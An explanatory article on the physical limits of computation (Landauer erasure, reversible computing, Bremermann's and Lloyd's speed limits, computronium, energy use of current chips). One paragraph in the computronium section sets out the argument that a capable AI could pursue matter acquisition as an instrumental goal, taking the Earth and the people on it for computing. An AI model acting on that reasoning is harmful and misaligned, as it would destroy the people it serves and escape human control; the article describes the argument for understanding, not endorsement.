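# Physical limits of computation and the use of Earth's matter for computing

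## What makes computation a physical process?

The physical limits of computation are the bounds that the laws of physics place on how fast any information-processing machine can run, how much it can store, how little energy it can turn into heat, and how large it can grow before its parts can no longer communicate effectively. They apply to laptops, brains and hypothetical planet-sized computers. The subject draws on thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and information theory. It also interests people outside physics, because some people who study advanced AI argue that a sufficiently capable system would have reason to take the Earth apart for computing material.

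Computing is something matter does. Bennett and Landauer (1985), in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*, treat electronic machinery, an abacus and a brain alike as carrying out physical processes, so it makes sense to ask how much energy a given calculation needs, how long it must take and how large the device must be. They had two precedents in mind. Nineteenth-century physicists had worked out the best efficiency any steam engine could reach, and in the 1940s Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories found how much information a noisy channel can carry, whatever code is used. Rolf Landauer and John Swanson, at IBM, began to apply the same kind of analysis to computers in about 1960.

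### How an object stores a bit and changes it

A bit is the unit of information, one choice between two distinguishable states. Any object can store a bit if it can be in either of two states and stay there long enough for something else to detect which. A computer's main memory stores each bit in a capacitor, a tiny component that holds electric charge, with one transistor attached. A transistor is a switch without moving parts. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, determines whether current can pass between the other two. To write a bit, the memory circuit turns the transistor on and lets charge flow into the capacitor for a 1 or drain out for a 0. Turning the transistor off keeps the charge in place, but some still leaks, so the circuit has to read and rewrite every bit many times a second.

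A transistor can also carry out a logical operation, which is one elementary step on one or a few bits. In a circuit that computes NOT, one terminal of the transistor connects to ground and another connects through a resistor to the power supply. The output is the voltage at the point between the resistor and the transistor. A high voltage on the transistor's gate (a 1) turns it on, which pulls the output down to ground (a 0). A low voltage on the gate turns it off, and the output rises to the supply voltage. With two transistors in a row instead of one, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. This circuit is called a NAND gate, and engineers can build any digital logic circuit from enough copies of it.

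Neurons compute with ions. At rest, the inside of the cell is roughly 70 millivolts below the outside. Signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage, and if it rises past a threshold, channels in the cell membrane open, sodium ions rush in and the voltage spikes for about a millisecond. The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, counts the position of those sodium ions as a bit, just as he counts the charge in a memory capacitor. A neuron that needs two simultaneous inputs to reach its threshold acts as an AND gate; if one input is enough, it acts as an OR gate. But a real neuron adds up signals from thousands of others, with different strengths and timings, so one spike probably represents much more than one logical operation. The spike is also too brief to serve as memory, and the brain stores longer-lasting information largely in the strengths of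 the connections between cells.

According to Tegmark, a memory must have many long-lived states. A name engraved on a gold ring is still legible years later, but a name traced on the surface of a pond disappears within a second. The substance must have many separate energy wells, which are low points where it settles and stays despite ordinary jostling. A substance with N wells can store log2 N bits, so two wells store one bit and 1,024 wells store ten. Gold is still a poor memory because engraving it takes much more energy than altering a hard drive or a synapse.

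### Energy, temperature and entropy

Energy is the capacity to do work. Its unit, the joule, is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre. Power is the energy used per second, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A calculation that needs very little energy in total can still need high power if it has to finish quickly.

Temperature describes how vigorously an object's particles move at random, and it determines which way heat flows, from hotter to colder. Physicists measure it in kelvins, counted from absolute zero, and room temperature is about 300 K. The typical energy of random thermal motion per particle is the temperature T times Boltzmann's constant k, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, which is about 4 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. An energy well has to be many times deeper than that to hold a bit reliably.

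Entropy is a count of possibilities. Take what an observer knows about a system, such as its volume and temperature, and ask how many detailed arrangements of its particles would fit that description. If the number is W, the entropy is

S = k ln W.

The logarithm makes entropies additive. Two systems with W1 and W2 possible arrangements have W1 × W2 together, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Without k, and with the logarithm taken to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. Ten coins under a cloth could lie in 1,024 ways, so their entropy is ten bits, but it is zero for anyone who lifts the cloth and looks. Scharf and Witkowski (2023) point out in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* that measures of this kind depend on an observer, who has to choose which variables to count. Ordinary matter has a lot of entropy. A kilogram of water at room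 temperature, for example, has about 4 × 10^26 bits, or a dozen or so per molecule. None of this is working memory, because the arrangement changes constantly and no device can set it or read it.

The connection to computing is that some operations discard information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs. If all four pairs are equally likely, the inputs carry two bits of information and the output carries only about 0.8 of a bit. Bit erasure also discards information. It resets a bit to the same state whether it held 0 or 1, so nobody can recover the earlier value from the machine.

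Bennett and Landauer use a rubber ball dropped from either one metre or two to illustrate where the missing information goes. While the ball bounces, its height shows where it started. Once friction has brought it to rest, the two cases look identical, and the ball's energy has become heat. In general, the laws of motion for individual particles never merge two states into one, so a distinction that disappears from the machine must pass into the random motion of its surroundings. Erasing one bit therefore releases a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, which is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K.

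### Why a FLOP is not a logical operation

A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Computer makers usually quote speed in FLOPS, or FLOPs per second. A single FLOP takes many logical operations. A standard 32-bit number uses one bit for the sign, eight for the position of the point and 23 for the digits, with one more digit implied. To multiply two such numbers, a circuit multiplies each of the 24 binary digits in one by each of the 24 in the other, which takes 576 one-bit multiplications. It then adds up the results, sets the position of the point and rounds.

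Scharf and Witkowski count roughly 1,000 bit operations per FLOP, based on 32 × 32 for 32-bit numbers. This is a reasonable order of magnitude, but the figure depends on how many bits each number has. The same rule gives about 4,100 for 64-bit numbers, the size Tegmark has in mind when he describes how vendors rate computers, and only 64 for the 8-bit numbers common in AI chips.

Published totals often mix units, so readers have to check which one is being used. Tegmark counts elementary operations such as bit flips and calls their rate FLIPS. Bremermann's limit, an estimate of the maximum processing rate of matter, is given in bits per second per kilogram. Scharf and Witkowski calculate that a machine running on nearly all of the Sun's output could perform at most about 10^47 bit operations per second, or 10^44 FLOPS. Comparing the 10^47 figure with a supercomputer's FLOPS rating would exaggerate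 the ratio a thousandfold.

That calculation divides the available power by the Landauer limit, so it counts erasures. Some logical operations erase nothing. NOT is one example, since its input can be recovered from its output. As Scharf and Witkowski state, the 10^47 figure is a ceiling on irreversible operations. It does not apply to reversible computing, which proceeds in steps that can run backwards.

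### Five separate limits

A computer can be far below four of the following limits and stuck at the fifth.

| Limit | What it caps | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Logical operations per second | Energy contained in the machine |
| Memory | Bits stored at one time | Number of distinguishable states |
| Energy per erasure | Bits erased per joule | Temperature |
| Heat rejection | Power the machine can use without overheating | Area and temperature of its surface |
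| Latency | How soon distant parts can respond to each other | Distance and the speed of light |

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) gives the rule that energy limits speed, while the number of degrees of freedom (independent ways a system can vary) limits memory. These limits follow from quantum mechanics. Norman Margolus explains on his research page, *Norm Margolus*, that a finite system with finite energy has only a finite number of fully distinct states and can move between them only at a finite rate. He therefore considers every physical system "close kin to digital computers".

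The table includes two kinds of energy. The speed limit depends on the energy a machine contains, including the energy in its mass, while the erasure limit depends on the energy that passes through it, arriving as power and leaving as heat. A kilogram of rock in a cave contains 9 × 10^16 joules as mass but receives almost no power, so its speed limit is enormous but it has almost no energy available for erasing bits.

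Larger computers are harder to cool. A cube-shaped machine that is twice as wide produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface through which to lose it. Signals also take longer to cross a larger machine. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so in a processor that takes three billion steps per second, no signal can travel more than ten centimetres in one step.

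Computation also has mathematical limits, which Scharf and Witkowski list alongside the physical ones. For some problems, the best known method needs twice as many steps each time the input grows by one item, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. There are also problems that no program can solve on any hardware.

### Ceilings, designs and existing machines

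A figure for how much a piece of matter can compute may be a limit set by physical law, an estimate for a proposed design, or a measurement of existing hardware. Confusing these three leads to far larger errors than confusion about FLOPs does. Bennett and Landauer wanted limits that rest only on fundamental principles, regardless of technology, and they conceded that the limits they had found were far from those that engineers faced. *Physical Limits of Computing*, a web page at the University of Florida, defends the same method but cautions that if present physics is seriously wrong, people will probably find out by pushing against its supposed limits.

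Tegmark estimated that the best computers of 2014 were about 38 orders of magnitude slower than the quantum limit allows. They used huge numbers of particles to store each bit, and most of their energy was mass that took no part in the computing. A decade of faster chips has closed only a few of those orders of magnitude. Engineers can't count on closing the rest, because the limit comes with no method for reaching it and no guarantee that any material could.

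Estimates based on particular computer designs are only as good as their assumptions about materials. Silicon's melting point, about 1,410 °C, limits silicon chips but not computation in general. Scharf and Witkowski observe that a mechanical computer made from tungsten could in principle operate up to 3,422 °C.

### Computronium

Computronium is matter arranged to compute as well as possible, which is a goal rather than a known material. Tegmark credits the word to Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli, who worked together in MIT's Information Mechanics Group, and cites a 1991 article in *Science*. The word had already appeared in the headline of Science News' *Computronium* (1990).

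In those years the two men were developing CAM-8, a computer for running cellular automata, which are grids of identical cells that repeatedly update their states according to the states of their neighbours. Toffoli (2021), in *Toffoli vita*, dates the work to 1987–1993 and writes that the design embodies "the concept of programmable matter". According to Margolus, the US defence research agency DARPA cancelled its parallel-computing projects before anyone had built a CAM-8 as large as the researchers wanted. In *Crystalline Computation* (1998), Margolus still expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be crystalline arrays of identical reversible elements. He estimated that if the elements were the size of molecules, a small chunk of "computeronium" (his spelling) would have more memory and processing power than all the world's computers of the time combined.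 Nobody has built the material. The word was already spreading by then, and when a member of a mailing list asked Eugene Leitl (1998) whether he had coined it, he replied by citing Margolus's paper.

Tegmark's own definition is broader and covers the most general substance that can process information as a computer. The substance's next state must depend on its present state in a complicated and preferably programmable way, so its atoms must be less ordered than in a rigid solid but more ordered than in a liquid or gas. At small scales it can be quite simple, because a device that performs a few elementary operations is universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can run any computation that another computer can. The definition therefore depends on how matter is arranged and requires no particular element, but it doesn't establish how well rock, iron or seawater would work.

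In the argument about AI, an agent has a final goal, something it wants for its own sake. More computation will usually help it achieve that goal, whatever it is, by improving its planning, prediction and design. With good enough technology, the agent could rearrange ordinary matter into computers. So it has a reason to take matter, including the matter of the Earth and of the people on it, even if it isn't hostile to anyone. Acquiring matter is then an instrumental goal, something the agent wants because it helps to achieve the final one. This conclusion holds only if the extra computation is worth more than the resources used to obtain it, there is enough energy and cooling to run the converted matter, and the agent has no easier source of matter or computation.

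## How little energy can a computation use?

The Landauer limit follows from the definition of entropy and the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. For example, a bit could be a particle that sits in either of two energy wells, the left for 0 and the right for 1. A machine has to reset this bit to 0, whatever its current value.

1. Before the reset, the particle is equally likely to be in either well. That makes W = 2 possibilities, so the entropy is k ln 2.
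2. After the reset, the particle is certainly in the left well. Now W = 1, and because ln 1 = 0, the entropy is zero.
3. The bit has lost k ln 2 of entropy. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least that much.
4. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. So Q/T must be at least k ln 2, which gives Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The particle also jostles about inside its well, but it does so equally before and after, so that contribution cancels.

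At 300 K the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, it is 2.9 × 10^-23 joules. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits at room temperature and a hundred times as many at 3 K. Running the computer at 3 K saves energy only if its surroundings are already cold. In a warm room, even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K, so each erased bit still releases 2.9 × 10^-21 joules into the room.

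Landauer's *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) reaches the same conclusion through mechanics. Someone who knows that the particle is in the wrong well can push it over the barrier and recover the energy by braking it on the way down. If it is already in the correct well, they can leave it there. Neither case has to dissipate energy. But a computer applies the same procedure to every bit, and without friction no single push can bring the particle to rest in the same place from either well, because the laws of motion never merge two states into one.

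The limit therefore applies to a bit whose value the machine can't compute from anything else it stores. If there is a second copy, the machine can use it to choose the right procedure for clearing the first, which can in principle use no energy. Reversible computing depends on clearing bits in this way.

An unreliable reset has a slightly lower minimum. Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum vs Classical Erasure*, give the least heat for a reset that succeeds with probability F as

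Q ≥ kT [ln 2 + F ln F + (1 − F) ln(1 − F)].

When F is 1, this is the Landauer limit. A reset that works 99% of the time must still release 92% as much heat.

Some philosophers of science, including John Earman and John Norton, have objected that arguments for the limit are circular or rest on faulty assumptions. The derivation above assumes the second law, so it can't independently support that law. But if the law is true, the limit still applies to anything engineers can build.

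### How to compute without erasing

Landauer knew that logic gates could avoid erasure. He described one, now called a Toffoli gate, with three inputs, p, q and r. It leaves p and q unchanged and flips r only when p and q are both 1. If r starts at 0, it ends up holding p AND q, so the gate computes AND without erasing its inputs. But each use needs a fresh 0 and leaves an extra bit behind, so a long program fills the memory with intermediate results. Clearing them would use as much energy as erasing along the way, so Landauer concluded that useful computers had to erase.

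His IBM colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) by observing that the leftover record isn't random, because the computation determines every entry. The machine can therefore compute forwards while recording each step, copy the answer to blank memory, and then run the computation backwards until the record is blank again. The backward run undoes the original answer but leaves the copy intact.

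A machine can use this method to check whether three bits a, b and c are all 1. In this example, they are. The machine also has two scratch bits and an answer bit, which all start at 0.

| Stage | Operation | Scratch 1 | Scratch 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | Flip scratch 1 if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | Flip scratch 2 if scratch 1 and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
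| Copy | Flip the answer if scratch 2 is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncompute | Flip scratch 2 if scratch 1 and c are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncompute | Flip scratch 1 if a and b are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same five operations give the right answer for all eight possible inputs, and they always return the scratch bits to 0. Each operation undoes itself when repeated, so none of the five erases any information.

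Bennett proved that this works for every program, using a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model that can run any computation. The reversible version takes about twice as many steps. The increase in memory is larger, because the record grows with the length of the job. A job with a million steps and a working memory of 100 squares would need a record of a million entries. To shrink the record, Bennett divided the job into segments, retraced each one as soon as it finished, and kept only a snapshot of the working memory. With 100 segments, the record never exceeds 10,000 entries and the snapshots fill another 10,000 squares, for a total of about 20,000. Clearing the snapshots then takes another backward run.

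The method leaves the input in memory along with the answer. Bennett showed that a machine can also clear the input if the input can be computed from the answer. His example of a physical process that comes close to reversible computing was the assembly of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a copy of a gene's instructions.

### What still costs energy

Retracing only works if every step went correctly. Thermal motion occasionally flips a bit, and a machine that finds and repairs the flip is left with a record of where it happened. The machine has to erase this record because it can't be worked out from anything else in the machine. Erasing it releases little heat if errors are rare. If one bit in a million flips between checks, the record contains about 2 × 10^-5 bits of information per bit checked, and the minimum heat per bit checked is the same fraction of the Landauer limit. At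 one flip in a thousand, it is about 1% of the limit.

A machine also needs room for data from outside, such as sensor readings and messages. It can't uncompute this data because it didn't compute it, so it has to erase old readings and messages to make room for new ones. In principle, this takes very little energy. Erasing a terabyte of completely unpredictable data at room temperature would release at least 23 billionths of a joule.

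The energy lost by moving things quickly is harder to avoid. Dragging an object through a fluid takes a force proportional to its speed, so moving it a distance d in a time τ wastes energy proportional to d²/τ. Halving the time doubles the loss. For a glass bead two micrometres across, moving one micrometre through water in one second, the loss is about 1.9 × 10^-20 joules, between six and seven times the Landauer limit. If the same move takes ten seconds, the loss falls to about two-thirds of the limit. Moving charge through an electrical resistance wastes energy in the same way.

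Erasing a bit quickly takes more energy because a fast reset pushes the bit further out of balance with its surroundings than a slow one does, and the extra work turns into heat. The physicists Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and John Bechhoefer calculated in 2020 that this extra work is inversely proportional to the reset time τ. The total work falls to kT ln 2 only for an infinitely slow reset.

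The size of the excess depends on what holds the bit. Neuser and colleagues compared a single quantum bit with an ordinary bit whose value is set by the majority of many tiny parts. The quantum bit needs repeated cooling steps, and any fixed number of steps limits its reliability, however much heat it releases. The ordinary bit can cool all its parts in a single step, and adding more parts makes it more reliable. In one simulation with 10^11 parts, it reached comparable reliability far sooner than the quantum bit and released a similar amount of heat.

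The time and heat needed to erase a memory can also depend on its starting state. In *Quantum Mpemba Speedups in the Thermodynamics of Landauer Erasure*, Chattopadhyay (2026) modelled a three-level quantum memory that could reach 0 sooner and release less heat when it started hotter. This happens when the hotter state contains less of the component that decays most slowly. The Landauer limit still holds in the model.

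### Laboratory tests

Antoine Bérut and colleagues first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012, more than fifty years after Landauer's paper. They used focused laser light to hold a microscopic bead in water in one of two wells. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, tilted the pair so that the bead moved to the chosen side, and raised the barrier again. The heat, which they calculated from the bead's recorded motion, fell towards kT ln 2 as they lengthened the cycle. In 2014 Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer tested the limit more precisely with a feedback trap, in which a computer tracks a particle and applies forces that imitate the two wells.

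Both experiments confirmed the principle, but a bead in water is useless as a memory. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues used a laser probe to measure the energy lost when a nanomagnetic bit flipped. The loss was 4.2 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K, 44% above the limit. In 2018 Rocco Gaudenzi and colleagues erased bits stored in molecular magnets at 1 K. The spins respond so quickly that the researchers could erase bits at high speed while using only the energy the limit requires.

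The 2026 test used a superconducting vortex, a whirlpool of electric current that carries a fixed amount of magnetic flux through a superconductor. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) cooled a niobium film 55 nanometres thick to 4.2 K and looked for places where a vortex could settle in either of two positions a few nanometres apart. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth while a magnetic sensor 300 nanometres above the film tracked its movement. When the vortex jumps between the two positions, its movement lags behind the force, and measuring this lag to find the energy lost in each cycle is far more sensitive than detecting the heat. An earlier experiment pushed a vortex out of a superconductor at 0.4 K and lost about 4 × 10^-19 joules per operation, roughly 100,000 times the limit at that temperature.

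In the best pair of wells, a full cycle took as little as four times the Landauer limit, or 1.6 × 10^-22 joules. A full cycle moves the vortex across the barrier twice, whereas an erasure moves it at most once, and not at all in the half of cases where the vortex is already in the right place. Under a gentle, slow push, the measured work fell below the limit. This doesn't violate any physical law, because the vortex was hopping between the wells by itself and couldn't have stored a bit.

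Fridman and colleagues therefore simulated a true erasure with the same wells. In the simulation, erasing a bit took about five times the energy limit at 150,000 cycles per second, and they expect about ten times the limit at up to 250 million. The experiment itself measured only the energy of moving the vortex.

Amir (2026) notes in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* that refrigeration greatly reduces the vortex memory's claimed million-fold advantage over current chips. Five times the limit at 4.2 K is 2 × 10^-22 joules. A perfect refrigerator removing that heat would release 1.4 × 10^-20 joules at room temperature, which is five times the limit at 300 K. Real refrigerators need much more energy than a perfect one and so release much more heat.

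### How far current chips are from the limit

Published estimates of the energy ordinary chips use range from about four to ten orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. They differ mostly because they count different things.

The gap between actual energy use and the limit is smallest for a single transistor. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, uses a 2017 figure of 10^-17 joules per switch, about 3,500 times the limit. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, puts the switching energy of conventional chips at about a million times the limit, but that figure is for a node in a working circuit, where a signal has to charge the wires and the inputs of other transistors.

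An arithmetic step involves many such switches. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and can perform about 10^15 FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, or 250 million times the limit for one bit. If each FLOP takes 16 × 16 bit operations, as a rule of thumb suggests, the chip uses roughly a million times the limit per bit operation, which agrees with Thornton's figure. A stricter comparison would count only the bits that the arithmetic discards. Takahashi estimates that a FLOP at N-bit precision discards between N and N log N bits. For 16-bit numbers that is 16 to 64 bits, which means the chip uses 4 to 15 million times the minimum energy.

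Moving data can take more energy than arithmetic. *The Price of Remembering* (Bergach, 2026) divides a computer's energy use into performing operations, keeping bits in fast memory and moving bits. On chips with 45-nanometre features, a generation from around 2008, adding two 64-bit numbers takes about a trillionth of a joule. Fetching them from a separate memory chip takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much.

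| What is counted | Energy in joules | Multiple of the limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one transistor (Takahashi) | 10^-17 | 3.5 × 10^3 |
| Switching a circuit node (Thornton) | about 3 × 10^-15 | about 10^6 |
| One 16-bit FLOP on an H100 | 7 × 10^-13 | 2.5 × 10^8 |
| One 64-bit addition, 45 nm (Bergach) | 10^-12 | 3.5 × 10^8 |
| Fetching one bit from another chip, 45 nm (from Bergach's range) | 8 × 10^-12 to 8 × 10^-11 | 3 × 10^9 to 3 × 10^10 |

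Storage is closer to the limit, at least for short periods. Keeping a bit in fast on-chip memory for about a nanosecond uses roughly 100 to 1,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase it. In main memory, where circuits have to keep refreshing the charge, keeping a bit until the next refresh uses roughly one million to ten million times that minimum.

Bergach also designed a 45-nanometre processor whose stored data circulates in rings, and simulated it gate by gate without manufacturing it. Holding one packet of data for one cycle took 0.82 trillionths of a joule, plus a little for each signal that changed. About four-fifths of the total energy went to delivering the clock signal that keeps the circuits in step. No law of physics requires sending this signal to idle storage, and changing the design to stop doing so cut the storage's idle energy by a factor of 39.

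However, thermal noise would flip signals with energies near the Landauer limit. If the chance of an accidental flip is roughly e^(−E/kT), keeping it to one in 10^17 requires a signal energy E of about 39 kT, or 56 times the limit. Conventional chips discard this energy each time a signal changes, so their energy efficiency will stop improving well before they reach the limit. To go further, a chip has to recover the energy.

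### Reversible chips

A conventional circuit charges each node from a supply at a fixed voltage V. If the node has capacitance C, the charge it holds per volt, this wastes ½CV² as heat, however low the switch's resistance. Discharging the node wastes the same amount again. Adiabatic circuits raise the supply voltage gradually, which keeps the voltage across the switch small, and then lower it again to draw the charge back out. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) gives the loss for a ramp lasting a time T as 2RC/T times the conventional loss, where R is the resistance of the switch. A ramp lasting 100 times RC would waste 2% as much.

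To draw charge back out, an adiabatic circuit needs a path that depends on the value it stored. If it has lost the information that selects the path, it has to dump the charge. Thornton points out that erasing a bit in an adiabatic gate therefore dissipates the full switching energy, about a million times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. This gives engineers a reason to use reversible logic long before their chips get near that limit.

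Real circuits recover much less energy than the formula predicts. Łukowski and colleagues simulated adiabatic gates in a commercial 16-nanometre process and found that they used up to about five times less energy than conventional ones, with the best results at reduced speeds and higher voltages. Transistors stop conducting below a certain voltage, so the last of the charge can't be recovered. Complex gates also trap some charge at internal points, and each gate briefly charges an output that it then has to drain. Slowing the circuit down doesn't remove these losses, and it gives current more time to leak through transistors that are supposed to be off, so below some speed, slowing down further increases the energy used per operation.

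Superconducting circuits may do better. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a design that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, though it would also need refrigeration.

The most advanced reversible silicon comes from Vaire Computing, a London company. In August 2025, its Ice River test chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a member of Vaire's technical staff who worked on reversible prototypes at MIT in the 1990s, says the chip is the first to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder, which matches a saving of about 30%, and 1.77 for a simple array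 of capacitors. The data ran at 500 MHz, well below the speed of a typical processor.

A few months earlier, Kahn (2025) had reported Vaire's claim that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Nobody outside the company had yet verified this. Hannah Earley, a co-founder, told eeNews Europe that the first chip's logic was deliberately simple (adders and shift registers) and that the second chip would concentrate on logic. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still described the company's silicon in 2026 as proof of concept. Vaire says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years, but a 30% saving on an adder is weak evidence for that forecast.

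The best argument for the technology is that many slow chips can replace one fast one. Earley told FirstPrinciples, a science website, that halving the clock speed cuts energy use by a factor of four. This is true of power, because each operation uses half the energy and there are half as many operations per second. Two chips running at half speed can therefore do the work of the original on half the power. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) adds that AI suits this approach because its calculations divide easily among processors. Cooler chips can also sit closer together, which shortens the distance data has to travel.

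But the buyer then needs twice as many chips, and most adiabatic designs already need about twice as many components because every signal travels as a complementary pair. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, thought Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but warned that it still had to scale up and recover more energy. Thornton doubts that general-purpose processors will work this way and expects the first uses to be repetitive calculations that keep the hardware constantly busy. Reversible arithmetic also saves little if most of the energy goes on storing and moving data, as Bergach's figures suggest.

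For a company buying chips, using extra hardware to save electricity and cooling makes sense only if the savings exceed the cost of the hardware. It would make much more sense for a machine with a planet's worth of material but too little cooling.

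## How fast can a kilogram of matter compute?

Reversible computing can in principle bring the heat released per step close to zero, but every step still takes time. In quantum mechanics, systems with more energy can change faster, and the conversion factor between energy and speed is Planck's constant h, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Physicists often quote two speed limits for a kilogram of matter, one from 1962 and one from 2000, and the second is exactly four times the first.

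### Bremermann's limit

In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), the Berkeley mathematician Hans Bremermann estimated how many bits per second could pass through all the channels inside a computer. He included the power supply in the computer's mass.

1. A machine has to represent each bit physically, for example by whether some part of it is at a higher or lower energy level. To read the bit, it must measure energy accurately enough to tell the levels apart. If its accuracy is ΔE, the best use of a fixed amount of energy is to divide it into portions of size ΔE, with one bit for each.
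2. A machine of mass m can't use more energy than mc², where c is the speed of light.
3. Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, ΔE Δt ≥ h, means that a measurement lasting a time Δt can't determine energy more accurately than h/Δt.
4. The machine can therefore read at most mc²Δt/h bits in a time Δt, which is a rate of mc²/h.

For one kilogram, mc² is 8.99 × 10^16 joules, so the limit is 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second. Bremermann rounded it up to 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram and called it a conjecture. He wanted to show that some problems are too large for exhaustive search on any computer. Chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves, but a kilogram of matter running at the limit since the Big Bang would have processed only about 6 × 10^67 bits.

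The third step is the weak one. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty relation, and he agrees that a precise energy measurement doesn't have to take a long time, as Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed in 1961. In the correct interpretation, which Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm found in 1945, ΔE is the spread in the system's own energy, and Δt is the time the system needs to change into a clearly different state. *Quantum speed limits* (Deffner and Campbell, 2017) adds that Jacob Bekenstein also found Bremermann's reasoning dubious. But Bekenstein derived essentially the same limit on information transfer from thermodynamics and the speed of light, so Bremermann's number was reasonable despite his faulty argument.

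### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Mandelstam and Tamm showed that a system needs a time of at least h/(4ΔE) to reach a state fully distinguishable from its starting state, where ΔE is the spread in its energy. This doesn't limit the speed of a system with a given average energy, because the spread can be arbitrarily large. For example, a system with a tiny chance of having an enormous energy can have a low average and a huge spread.

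Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, closed this gap in 1998. They proved that the time also has a minimum set by the average energy:

t ≥ πħ/2E = h/4E.

Here ħ is h/2π, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level.

The simplest example has two energy levels, 0 and 2E. A quantum system can be in a superposition, which combines several levels at once. Each level's contribution has a phase, which behaves like the hand of a clock and turns at a rate equal to the level's energy divided by h. If the system combines the two levels equally, its average energy is E. The hand for the lower level stands still, while the hand for the upper level turns 2E/h times per second. After half a turn, at t = h/4E, it points the opposite way:

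(|0⟩ + |2E⟩)/√2 becomes (|0⟩ − |2E⟩)/√2.

These two states are orthogonal, so a suitable measurement can always tell them apart. Another half turn returns the system to its starting state. The system is therefore a bit that flips as fast as the theorem allows. If E is one electronvolt, roughly the energy of a chemical bond, each flip takes about 10^-15 seconds.

The general proof covers any number of levels. Let p_n be the probability of finding the system at energy E_n. The overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is

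S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ).

It equals 1 at the start and 0 when the system reaches an orthogonal state.

1. The real part of S is Σ p_n cos(E_n t/ħ).
2. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).
3. Applying this to every term, with x = E_n t/ħ, gives Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S.
4. When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero. This leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so t ≥ πħ/2E.

A system that moves through a long series of distinct states can't change state as fast as one that alternates between two. Margolus and Levitin showed that in a repeating cycle of N orthogonal states, each step takes at least (N − 1)/N × h/2E. This minimum is h/4E for two states and approaches h/2E for a long cycle. They concluded that one more joule of energy lets a computer perform at most about 3 × 10^33 more operations per second.

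### Lloyd's figure for one kilogram

Lloyd applied the theorem to logic gates. A gate with average energy E can flip a bit at most 4E/h times per second, and he showed that a Toffoli gate, from which engineers can build any logic circuit, can run at the same rate. If the gates have all the energy in a kilogram of mass, the total is

4 × 8.99 × 10^16 / 6.63 × 10^-34 = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

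Lloyd's formula, 4mc²/h, gives a rate four times that of Bremermann's, mc²/h. The two-level example accounts for this factor. A system with average energy E uses a level at 2E, which doubles the rate, and the bit flips after half a turn of the phase instead of a full one, which doubles it again. Bremermann also counted bits sent through channels, while Lloyd counted operations performed by gates. At Margolus and Levitin's slower rate for long sequences, a kilogram could pass through 2.7 × 10^50 distinct states per second.

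Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't change the total number of operations per second, because with twice as many gates, each one has half the energy and runs at half the speed.

| Gates | Energy per gate (joules) | Operations per second per gate | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| 10^9 | 9 × 10^7 | 5.4 × 10^41 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| 10^25 | 9 × 10^-9 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^50 |

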